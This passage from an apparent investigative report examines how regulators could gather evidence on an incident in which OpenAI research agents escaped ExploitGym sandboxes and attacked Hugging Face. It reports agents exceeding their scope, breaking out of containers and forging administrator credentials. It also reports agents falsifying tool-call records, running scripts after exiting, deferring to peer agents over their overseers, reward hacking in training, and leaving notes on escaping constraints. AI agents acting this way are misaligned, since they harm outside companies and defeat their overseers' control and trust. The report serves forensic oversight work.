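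Stopping rules end a run when the agent submits an answer, uses up its budget or meets some other condition. An agent with an impossible task may keep looking for a forbidden route if the harness gives it no way to report the problem and finish. METR searched its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person to the hacking. It found three to six, none of which alerted anyone. One considered notifying someone and then reasoned, "No user." The tool list and system prompt would show whether these agents could reach a person, and the run settings would show what else could have ended their runs.

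The last step is the call to the scorer, which is dangerous if the agent can still affect the machine that does the scoring. Agents in the July runs left behind scripts that would run when any process read the flag file and send details to the message board. A few of these scripts worked after their agents had exited, and one returned the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The code that calls the scorer would show whether the harness was supposed to shut down everything the agent left running.

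### How much a harness changes behaviour

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

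| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, changing the harness added between 36 and 80 points. Effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize, which ran the test, could not read the preserved reasoning that the model received through the Provider Adapter. A regulator investigating a business that uses a harness like this might have to get that reasoning from the developer.

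OpenAI had made a similar comparison with an earlier model in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score rose to 38.3% and the model needed about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models do better with its own settings, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the same conclusion.

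These tests measure skill at puzzles, so they don't show whether a harness affects how likely a model is to break rules. They do show that the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses, so a comparison before and after an incident can easily mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A developer that reports safer behaviour from a new model could make the same mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its scope. Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra in none. Before attributing the difference to Astra's training, a regulator would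 have to confirm that both models ran with the same harness, prompt and safeguards.

The best evidence on how prompts and harnesses affect a model's conduct comes from OpenAI, which found that attacks on infrastructure fell a hundredfold when it used its production harness and system prompt. The production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, while OpenAI describes its usual prompts for research evaluations as "lightweight, generic". OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Its report also calls the harness ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. Four sets of runs on the same model, testing each prompt in both the research and production harnesses, would separate the effects. If the prompt accounts for most of the fall, OpenAI could easily add it to research runs, but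 the protection would last only as long as the model kept obeying it.

### What the agents at OpenAI were told

One of METR's agreed questions was about the prompts and instructions, and the answer is two short paragraphs long. METR paraphrases the task text, which said that the agent should use only the specified vulnerability and would fail if it used another approach. OpenAI describes its evaluation prompts in general terms without quoting the one used in these runs. METR quotes many of the agents' messages to one another and passages of their reasoning, but the public cannot read the exact wording of OpenAI's instructions to the agents.

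An investigator would need the prompt's exact wording because METR's paraphrase fits two quite different prompts. One describes how OpenAI will score the task: "Solutions that do not use this vulnerability will receive no credit." The other limits what the agent may do: "Do not access any system except the target." An agent that received only the first might treat an attack on another company as a poor way to earn credit, and look for a way to get credit for it anyway. Much of the agents' reasoning about the scorer follows this pattern. But one agent also reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, which suggests either that the prompt contained a limit of the second kind or that the agent inferred one.

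Some agents also treated the board, where other agents posted messages, as a superior. Agents read it by listing folders on the package server, so each message reached the model as text returned by a tool. Under an instruction hierarchy, such text should have had no more authority than a web page. One agent that had promised to sacrifice its own task for an experiment reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Another found credentials for an outside cloud service and, in METR's paraphrase, noted that the board had not prohibited their use. But deferring to the board could also restrain agents. One asked there for permission to use a hijacked account to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

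Obedience to peers explains only part of the attack. METR used a model to label the motives of 100 agents, and 25 of them had direct assignment or division of labour among their reasons for joining. Far more had an interest in the scorer. METR writes only that agents "may have" taken their peers' requests as instructions. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate could explain why, but METR's terms did not let it investigate this.

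The prompt would help here too. One agent observed, in another paraphrase, that the task did not tell agents to help each other and that the board was therefore risky. Even if that is accurate, the system prompt may have mentioned other agents. A general line encouraging teamwork, left over from runs that used the collaboration tool, would make the agents' deference much easier to understand. If the prompt instead told them to ignore instructions found in tool results, their deference would more clearly be a failure of training.

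### One transcript, three causes

The same record can support different findings, as in this hypothetical case. A company runs a coding agent on its own systems with the task "Get the nightly build passing by 6 a.m." (A build turns source code into a working program.) The company gives investigators a transcript that begins with this task and omits the system prompt. The build fails because of an outdated library on a package server that several teams share. The agent reasons, "I have write access to the package server, so I can replace the library there," and does so. The build passes, but another team's service, which needed the old library, goes down for a day.

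The prompt may have been ambiguous. If the agent received only the task, with no instruction to leave shared systems alone, replacing the library was a plausible reading of the request.

The harness may have been too permissive. Suppose the system prompt included the sentence "You may use any access you have; the harness blocks everything off limits." Suppose also that the approved design gave agents read-only access to the package server, but an engineer had widened that access a month earlier to fix another problem and had forgotten to change it back. The agent would then have followed its instructions, but the harness would have lacked the control they relied on.

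The model may instead have a trained disposition to finish tasks by any available means. Suppose the system prompt included "Change nothing outside this repository. If that is not enough, stop and report," and the agent legitimately needed write access to the server to publish its own packages. In that case, the agent broke a clear rule.

| Cause | Assembled input just before the change | Permission file and its history | Earlier tests of the same model |
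|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | No limit on which systems to change | Access matches the approved design | Model keeps to clear limits |
| Over-permissive harness | Leave to use any access the harness allows | Write access left open by mistake | Model keeps to clear limits |
| Trained disposition | Clear ban on changes outside the repository | Access matches the approved design | Model often breaks clear limits |

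Investigators can use the full input the model received to tell whether an ambiguous prompt or a trained disposition caused the incident, and the permission file's history to check whether the harness was faulty. They need more evidence to establish a disposition, because a single run could be a rare lapse. Tests that gave the same checkpoint clear limits would show how often it broke them. If the company has no such test results, investigators would have to run the tests themselves.

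The investigators must also get the input the model received just before it acted. If the first input banned changes to the library but a summary dropped the ban before the agent made its change, investigators who saw only the first input would think the model had disobeyed. The later input would show them that the fault was in the harness's memory. The company can rewrite a prompt or correct a permission in an afternoon, but a problem with the model's disposition may require more training or the withdrawal of the model, and it will also be present in every other product that uses the model.

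Real incidents can have all these causes at once. OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope, which suggests that they did not simply misunderstand the prompt. Unauthorised probing rose during training, which suggests that the model had a disposition to do it. Yet the hundredfold fall suggests that a stricter prompt and harness can restrain such a disposition, at least in the model that OpenAI tested, which its report does not name. A developer that blames only the training or only the prompt therefore leaves part of the incident unexplained, either why it ran the model with a lightweight prompt or why the model needed a stricter one.

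### Intent and care

An instruction is good evidence of what a developer wanted. OpenAI told its agents to use one vulnerability in one target, which is hard to reconcile with wanting them to attack another company. When a prompt directs the harmful conduct, as the change to Grok's did, somebody intended the instruction, though perhaps not its effects. To find out who that was and whether anyone approved the change, an investigator needs the change history, with the author, the reviewer and the reason given at the time.

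The same instruction is much weaker evidence that the developer took care. Forbidding a shortcut shows that the developer foresaw someone taking it, which raises the question of what else it did to prevent that. OpenAI told its agents that other approaches would fail, but did not check for them. A written limit is also a poor safeguard if the harness grants the access that the limit forbids.

Investigators can learn as much from the instructions a developer left out as from those it included. OpenAI had a stricter system prompt for its customers but did not use it for research models. Measuring full cyber ability is a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking, since the test consists of hacking, but it is a less obvious reason to omit an instruction to attack only the assigned target. A stricter prompt might have made the models refuse parts of the test, but OpenAI could have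 tried it and compared the scores.

Whether the omission was careless depends on what OpenAI knew when it launched the runs. It created the test behind the hundredfold figure only after the incident, so the figure doesn't show what the company knew at launch. A regulator would want any earlier comparison of research and production prompts, the drafts and review comments for the ExploitGym instructions, and any messages in which staff discussed adding a limit. If a researcher had proposed a limit in June and a colleague had rejected it because it lowered scores, that exchange would be far better evidence of whether OpenAI took care than the prompt itself.

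## Evaluation environments and re-running the incident

OpenAI's instructions limited its agents to one vulnerability in one target, but the environment gave them a route to another company. An investigator can learn most of what the environment allowed from its files and settings. The investigator may have to run agents again to learn whether a different environment would have prevented the attack. That is expensive and somewhat dangerous, and it requires access to the model.

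### What to obtain

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which each task uses two containers. The agent works in the first, which holds a program's source code, a compiled copy and an input that triggers a known flaw. The second runs the same program and holds the flag. A controller creates the second container and can reset it when the agent asks. A proxy blocks outside connections, except to a short list of software sources, partly to stop agents from looking up answers.

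OpenAI ran the benchmark on its own infrastructure, so the paper does not show what the July agents could reach. A regulator would need the following material, as it stood during the run.

| Part | What to obtain |
|---|---|
| Container images | Exact copies, with a hash of each; the operating system version of the machines underneath |
| Network rules | The rules in force for the run; every service the agent could reach, and everything those services could reach |
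| Credentials | What each one permitted, and which runs shared it |
| Package server | Software version, settings and stored contents |
| Task files | The files as run, any changes from the published version, and the results of earlier attempts |
| Scorer | Code, settings and the record of each scoring decision |
| Safeguards | Those that protect the developer's products, with a note of which were off and who approved that |
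| Change history | The date, author and reason for every change to the items above |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. It changes if the contents change, so it identifies an image more reliably than a name does. According to OpenAI, starting on July 9 an agent tricked the package server into storing an agent-made image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the false image, but an investigator who later requested the trusted image by name could have received the false one.

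The machines that run the containers matter because containers on one machine usually share the core of its operating system. On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in that core to break out of a container and take over the machine. An inventory that covered only the containers would have omitted the flaw.

### Why the intended design is not enough

OpenAI meant to isolate each run in its own container, with no direct route to the internet. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network rules blocked it. The agent then got out through flaws in the package server, which an inspector would have missed by testing only the network rules.

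The isolation between agents failed in a similar way. Their containers were separate, but METR explains that the package server did not keep its users' activity apart. An agent with only the permissions needed to install software could create folders that other agents could read. After the outage in early July, OpenAI stopped giving new research runs the shared credential, blocked the server's known weak points and restricted the requests that agents could make. The main message board appeared two days later. A copy of the environment from July 4 would therefore be the wrong one for studying the Hugging Face attack, and an investigator would need the change history to know that.

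The flags are another example. Wang and colleagues describe them as "dynamically generated", which suggests an agent could not predict them. Agents in the July runs worked out that the flags came from a formula that combined task details with a default seed, or starting value. One agent then extracted a real flag and found it matched the formula's result. OpenAI had apparently left the seed at its default. A secret seed would have prevented agents from computing flags this way, and an investigator could check the setting in minutes.

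In the published benchmark, an agent passes only if it submits the right flag and an AI judge, after reading the transcript, decides that it used the intended vulnerability. Wang and colleagues tried two judges on 58 runs that people had already labelled. One agreed with the human labels on all 58 runs and the other on 56. In their experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but passed the judge on only 120. OpenAI's version omitted the judge, so anyone who relied on the paper, as the agents did, would have been wrong about how OpenAI scored the runs.

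OpenAI had also switched off the filter that blocks dangerous cyber requests, as Wang and colleagues did in their main experiments. Without it, OpenAI depended far more on the sandbox. Separate documents could accurately describe the missing filter and the sandbox without anyone having considered whether the sandbox was strong enough on its own. A regulator should ask who, if anyone, judged that it was and what tests supported that judgment.

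### Impossible tasks

METR reports that Wang and colleagues, who wrote the ExploitGym paper, estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. The estimate does not appear in the paper, which says only that some failures may come from vulnerabilities that nobody could exploit, and that Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task.

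The figure seems to come from *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post that METR links to. Its writer emailed the benchmark's authors, who estimated that 60–70% of the tasks were solvable with ordinary security defences switched off. The post does not explain how they reached this estimate, and it gives the number of tasks as 869 rather than 898. It also notes that OpenAI may have run the tests with the defences on, which would make more tasks impossible. The benchmark's authors know it best, but a regulator should ask them for the basis of their estimate before relying on it.

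OpenAI's own count is hard to reconcile with the estimate. If no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, models have solved the other 700, so at most 22% can be impossible. The difference may be due to the scorer. If OpenAI counted any correct flag as a solution, the 700 could include tasks that agents solved through a vulnerability other than the intended one, so more than 198 tasks could be impossible to solve as intended.

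A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all the agents together solved 239 tasks and left 659 unsolved. For the tasks that mattered most in an incident, a security expert can look for a specific reason why no solution exists. For example, the agent that founded the main message board concluded that the target program discarded the faulty code's output without using it, so the flaw could not affect anything else. An expert could check this in the source code.

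Some impossible tasks result from a mismatch between two parts of the environment. On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It tried to get the package server to fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. An inspector who had the task file but not the network rules would have seen nothing wrong with the task.

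Tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, and they were about 47 times as likely to come up there as tasks that some model had solved. But an agent with an unsolvable task tends to keep working for longer, and agents with longer runs were more likely to join the board. These figures alone do not separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of a long run.

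They also do not show that an impossible task will lead every model to attack. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a vulnerability was useless. More rarely, agents that decided this searched the target software for new weaknesses. Breaking into another company is a much larger step. But because the paper dates from May 2026 and two of its authors worked at OpenAI, a regulator could reasonably ask whether anyone there considered what a more persistent model would do with the same tasks.

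### Reading, replaying and running again

An investigator can read an environment's code and settings without running anything. This can establish what was possible, for example that a computed flag would have passed, but not which of several openings an agent would take.

A replay repeats the recorded commands in a rebuilt environment, without the model. It tests whether the actions had the effects shown in the transcript, which is useful when agents have tampered with the transcripts. In one July run, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agent had secretly substituted another command as an experiment. A replay in a clean container would print "REAL" and expose the substitution.

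Investigators can also replay an attack against a repaired system. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights by sending the package server a forged token, which the server wrongly replaced with a valid one. A replay can show whether a patched server rejects the same request, but recorded commands do not adapt, so it does not show what the agent would have tried next. When the network rules stopped the agent on July 9, for example, it found another way out. OpenAI's finding that its auto-review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions has the same limitation.

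To find out whether a factor changes how often agents attack, an investigator has to rerun the model many times, changing only that factor. Wang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's safety filters. With the filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before its first tool call. This is good evidence that the filters would have stopped a similar model from attempting the benchmark, but weaker evidence about a model that has already begun an attack.

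Another experiment in *ExploitGym* shows how a comparison can mislead. *ExploitGym* took the tasks that agents had solved and reran them with standard security defences switched on. Claude Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Some of that fall may be chance, because an agent that solved a task by luck might fail it the second time even under the same conditions. Repeating the tasks with the defences still off would have measured this. A chart in the paper suggests that chance could have a considerable effect. In a separate trial with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview had solved 127 tasks after two hours, compared with its original total of 157, although it may have worked differently because it had more time.

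Investigators who re-run an incident have chosen a run that went badly, so the repeat will probably go better whatever they change. If they test only the repaired environment, they may credit the repair with an improvement that would have happened anyway. They need to re-run the original environment as well.

For the Hugging Face incident, useful trials would include these.

| The one change | What fewer attacks would suggest |
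|---|---|
| Replace the unsolved tasks with hard ones that models have solved | Impossible tasks contributed |
| Keep the tasks but reduce the token budget | Long runs contributed |
| Give each agent its own package server | Contact between agents contributed |
| Let agents report that a task is impossible and finish | Having no way to stop contributed |
| Use a checkpoint from the start of the training run | Later training contributed |

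### How many runs are enough

Suppose that a model attacks an outside system in a proportion *p* of runs. The chance that one run passes without an attack is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one attack is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, investigators need at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task with a two-hour limit, which gives a rough price per run.

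| True rate of attack | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $100,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $1 million |

These cost estimates are too low for the July runs, many of which lasted for days. Even so, a few hundred runs of a single agent would probably cost less than the $400,000 of computing that METR used.

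The formula also limits what an investigator can conclude from a clean result. If 299 runs produce no attack, the true rate is probably below 1%, but it could be 0.5%. If agents attack in 10% of runs in the original environment and in none of 299 runs in the repaired one, the results support the claim that the repair made attacks at least ten times rarer. To support a claim that it made them a hundred times rarer, the developer would need about 3,000 clean runs.

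Rare behaviour matters much more when many agents are running. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, 20,000 agents working separately would have an 86% chance of producing at least one. An investigator who ran 299 agents would have a 3% chance of seeing one.

### Agents that influence one another

The formula assumes that one run does not affect another. That may be roughly true of the agents before they found the message board, but afterwards one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face therefore were not 700 independent pieces of evidence that the model tends to attack.

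Statisticians have a standard correction for this, which they use for surveys of people in the same household or school. A group of *m* members provides about as much information as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they all do the same thing. With 1,200 agents and a ρ of 0.5, the result is about two. Nobody has measured ρ for the July agents, but more than 90% of those established on the board joined the attack, so it may well be high.

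In the extreme case, the whole group counts as a single run. At $34.55 each, 10,000 agents would cost about $350,000, and 299 such groups would cost more than $100 million. An investigator could afford only a few, and three runs without an attack would still be consistent with a 63% chance of an attack in each run.

Investigators could spend less by studying the steps separately. They could first run agents alone, each with its own package server, and count how many leave messages for others. They could then give new agents a recorded copy of the board and count how many join the attack. Each agent would have its own copy, so the runs would be independent again. Since joining was so common in July, a few dozen runs might be enough for this step. The method would miss anything that developed through several days of exchanges, such as the agents' rules for claiming work and vetoing one another's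 plans. To study those developments, investigators would need some trials with groups of agents.

### Obstacles to a re-run

Two runs with identical settings can differ because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. An early difference can change what the agent does later. When agents share a server, the order in which their requests arrive also varies. An investigator should therefore compare how often attacks occur under different conditions, rather than expect to reproduce the July attack step by step.

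The outside world has also changed since July, and investigators could not let agents attack Hugging Face again. A re-run would need an imitation of the site with the flaws it had then, preferably one that Hugging Face helped to build. Recorded responses may be enough for a replay, but in a new trial an agent would soon make a request that has no recorded response. The agent might also notice that the site is an imitation and behave differently.

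The package server was a product of the software company JFrog. Investigators would need the old version with OpenAI's settings, which OpenAI no longer runs in its research environment. JFrog may be able to help, because it worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the patches.

The greatest danger in re-running the incident is that the agents could escape again. A copy of the old server would contain stolen credentials and the attack tools agents had stored there. The July 19 agents used such leftovers to regain administrator access. Investigators should replace every live credential with a dummy. They should also test both a clean server and one with the old contents, because an agent that finds ready-made tools may behave differently from one that has to invent them.

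The July agents got around network rules, so a re-run should take place on machines with no physical connection to the internet or to the developer's other systems, with local copies of any software the agents need. Staff should watch the run and be able to cut the power. These precautions would make the environment less like the original, and investigators would have to report the differences with their results.

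### The locked model

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the known runs of models in the internal research model's family and restricted access to the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the remaining copies elsewhere and began changing the checkpoints' encryption keys, so neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run the model.

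The security case for this is strong. Agents running on this model did most of the damage, and anyone who stole the weights could use them without OpenAI's controls. Leaving copies in the research environment also made accidental use more likely. OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family still in use on July 29, six days after it had reported the family shut down.

But without the model, nobody outside OpenAI can test the most important explanations of the attack. METR had earlier published a list of questions for this kind of investigation. Its agreement with OpenAI left out the questions of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. Transcripts can help answer the first, but the other two require experiments on the model or records of its training.

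GPT-5.6 Sol is an imperfect substitute for the internal model. Investigators could use it to test the effects of the server and the tasks, because it took part in the attack and OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale. But OpenAI had trained the internal model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. If that training is why most of the attacking agents ran on the internal model, tests on Sol would miss the cause.

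Encrypted checkpoints can still be used as evidence as long as OpenAI keeps them, along with the keys and the software needed to run them. OpenAI can justify keeping the model away from ordinary research, but not from every investigator indefinitely. It already allows models to be restarted case by case, in a restricted environment with monitoring and review. A regulator could ask for supervised re-runs on similar terms, and in the European Union the Commission has the power to evaluate models itself.

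The safest first test would be one in which the model cannot act. OpenAI's staff would load the model on an isolated machine, so the weights would never leave the company. They would give it the recorded input from just before a decisive step, such as the first use of a stolen Hugging Face credential. The model would write its next tool call, but no harness would carry it out. Investigators could repeat this a few hundred times, then change one sentence of the input, for example to describe the scorer accurately, and run the test again to compare the results.

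This would show what influences the model at that step, but not how often an agent gets there or what it does after a failure. Full trials would be justified if those questions remained important and the isolated environment had withstood attacks by other capable models. The regulator should choose the conditions, number of runs and stopping rules before the trials begin, so that nobody can end them when the results look favourable.

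### What training records add

Soon after OpenAI presented its timeline, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspected that the key to the incident was that the behaviour began during training. The timeline dated a new training run to May 7, one day before the agent with the spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet. The attack on Hugging Face came later, during an evaluation, but OpenAI's technical report partly supports his suspicion.

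OpenAI searched the reasoning in past runs and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not inspect. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. The finished work would have looked excellent, so investigators would need both the training transcript and the reward to see that OpenAI's system had rewarded the agent for breaking in.

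Agents communicated without permission at a fairly constant rate during one of these training runs, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A developer that tracked only the total could have missed this increase. OpenAI's chart of agents probing their environment covers only part of one training run, and METR says that OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the model. A regulator would need the full data series, the definitions used to compile it and a sample of the runs it counts.

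The regulator should also ask OpenAI for the training tasks it knew were faulty, the dates it fixed them, the rewards agents received for forbidden solutions, and model checkpoints from before and after the behaviour increased. An increase during training does not prove that those rewards caused it, because the tasks or token budgets may have changed at the same time. Running the checkpoints in the same environment would show when the model itself changed. Training a smaller model with and without the faulty tasks would test the cause more directly, though a small model might not learn the same habits.

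Regulators can also use training records to help identify other models that may have the same problem. The agents that regained administrator access on July 19 used a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since released, although OpenAI says the two had different later training. METR's terms did not let it investigate whether the locked model had contributed to production models indirectly, for example by generating training data for them. A regulator should ask for a list of every model that was trained on the locked model's faulty tasks or outputs, or that was built from its earlier checkpoints, because locking away one model's weights does not change behaviour that another model has already learned.

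## Keeping the evidence and checking that it is genuine

An investigator can read the logs or re-run an incident only if the developer has kept the evidence and nobody has changed it. Preservation means keeping evidence intact. Spoliation is the loss, alteration or destruction of evidence that someone had a duty to keep. A chain of custody records who held each item, when, and what they did with it. For example, OpenAI told METR that it copied the agents' main message board on July 20, and METR began work on July 29. A court would want to know who made the copy, where OpenAI stored it for those nine days and who could have edited it.

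### When the duty begins

In the United States, a company has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has asked it to. That includes switching off any automatic deletion. A federal statute also makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not started yet.

OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence had almost certainly begun by July 20. It had evidence that its agents had broken into another company, and according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the victim had already gone to law enforcement. The duty arguably began earlier. On July 5, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over one of its own servers, which would not usually lead to a lawsuit. But an internal team had seen agents on the internet in May, and OpenAI later found that agents had used other people's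 exposed Hugging Face credentials that month. If anyone at OpenAI knew about the credentials at the time, the company had more reason to expect a claim.

A company that loses evidence after the duty to keep it begins does not automatically face a penalty. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when an electronic record is lost because the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and no other source can replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the record was unfavourable, only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of the record. State courts have their own rules, some stricter. A company that wiped a machine to stop an attack would have a reasonable defence, but a weaker one if it could have copied the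 disk first.

### Containment against preservation

Responders want to remove compromised machines, but investigators want them left untouched as evidence. On July 5, OpenAI met both needs by taking the package server offline and preserving its storage. It had a rebuilt server running less than six hours after responders opened a security incident.

Preserving evidence was harder on July 19 because the agents were still active inside OpenAI's infrastructure. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Some evidence was already gone by then. OpenAI's chronology lists the deletion at 17:11 of containers and disks that agents had created, but not who carried it out. OpenAI changed much more over the following hours and days.

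| What OpenAI changed from July 20 | What its report indicates about copies |
|---|---|
| Removed files that agents had stored with an outside service, "Organization 1" | Preserved them as part of the removal |
| Disabled 311 storage areas used for messages | Disabled, not deleted; METR received a July 20 copy of the main board |
| Wiped and reinstalled compromised machines | No mention of a copy |
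| Rebuilt a cluster, a database and storage systems | No mention of a copy |
| Shut down six computing units and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by agents | No mention of a copy |
| Moved the internal research model's checkpoints to restricted storage | Kept there; OpenAI removed the available copies from their original locations |

OpenAI may well have copied the machines before wiping them. It had help from outside specialists, including the security company CrowdStrike, and copying disks is routine in such work. But a regulator should ask early whether it did, because a wiped machine may have held programs in memory, local logs and files that appear in no transcript. This matters most for the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, which METR's terms excluded.

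A workable order for responders would be as follows.

1. Snapshot. Pause each compromised machine from outside and copy its disk and memory. An agent on a paused machine cannot delete anything, and the contents of memory disappear when the power goes off. Save the logs of the system that launches runs, and suspend automatic deletion.
2. Hash. Compute a hash of each copy and send the list to someone who has no access to the affected systems.
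3. Isolate. Move the copies to storage that neither agents nor ordinary administrators can change. Disconnect the original machines and revoke their credentials.
4. Rebuild. Install new machines from clean software, never from the snapshots.

If agents are attacking someone else, responders should block outgoing traffic before they start preserving evidence. A network block leaves the disks intact, so the investigation loses little. If thousands of machines are involved, responders may not have time to copy every disk. They could copy the disks of all machines known to be compromised and of a random sample of the others, in case the agents spread further than anyone realised.

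Model weights need an extra precaution when their encryption keys change, because encrypting a file with a new key changes the stored file's hash. OpenAI began changing the keys on its checkpoints, so it would need hashes of the unencrypted weights from before and after the change to prove that it still has the same model. Before it removes a duplicate, it should also check that the duplicate's hash matches that of the copy it is keeping, since two checkpoints from the same training run can have similar names.

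### The states' preservation notice

On August 3, two weeks after OpenAI began wiping machines, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent the company a notice to preserve eleven categories of material. These include everything about the intrusion, how OpenAI discovered it, the unreleased model, and OpenAI's internal reviews and public statements. The notice also covers ExploitGym and similar tests, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, safety procedures, complaints about safeguards, and the staff who knew about any of this.

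The eighth category is notes that an agent left "apparently for future versions of itself", along with whatever OpenAI did in response. The attorneys general took that phrase from a Reuters report, which described notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. The notes are evidence, but they are dangerous to leave in place, as were the leftovers that agents used on July 19. OpenAI should remove them from any system that agents can reach and keep a sealed copy, with a record of where they were found, when they were written and every account that read them. Investigators could use that record to find out which later agents had seen the instructions.

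The notice had little legal force of its own. It was worded as a request ("we ask") and cited no law that would compel OpenAI to preserve anything. It warned of sanctions for spoliation if litigation followed, but a court would impose those to enforce OpenAI's existing duty to preserve evidence. The notice's practical effect was that, after August 3, OpenAI could not plausibly claim that it did not expect the states to act or did not know what they considered relevant.

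The wording is broad enough to cover logs and model weights but mentions neither, so OpenAI had to work out which deletion schedules to stop. A better notice would specify the systems and dates, request a list of everything already lost, and require written confirmation that automatic deletion is off. Alabama, one of the fifteen states, later made preservation compulsory. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to report any loss immediately and to identify who destroyed a document, when, how and why.

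A notice also has to cover more than the incident that prompted it. California has since sued OpenAI, and according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that cites NBC News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 public. If that is right, a notice limited to the Hugging Face incident would have left the records of most of these incidents unprotected. The fifteen states avoided this by asking for material on any earlier intrusion, although their list might still not cover an incident in which an agent never entered another system.

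### Records that an agent could change

METR found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, and all of the cases it found were small tests. METR cannot rule out subtler cases, but thinks it would have seen some of intermediate severity if agents had gone that far. OpenAI said that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That could also be correct if those logs differ from the record METR received, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to edit a log afterwards. An investigator should ask OpenAI exactly which log it meant.

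The message board raises a similar doubt. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed, and it considers it unlikely that they materially altered its copy. But its investigation ended at July 13. OpenAI's chronology shows that agents forged administrator credentials for the package server that morning, and that other agents did the same on July 19. Before OpenAI copied the board, agents could therefore have had the power to change it on at least two days.

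On July 19 agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. An investigator should still find out whether the credentials would have let someone suppress or fake sensor data, because OpenAI relied on the tool for its alerts.

If an agent could write to a record, an investigator needs to confirm it with another record that the agent could not change. For example, when a transcript shows a download from Hugging Face, the best confirmation is a Hugging Face log stored where the agent had no access.

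### Storage, hashes and timestamps

Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting old ones before a set date. It should have its own accounts, with credentials kept out of any system that agents can reach. It protects entries only after they arrive, so if an agent supplies a false result, the storage will preserve it.

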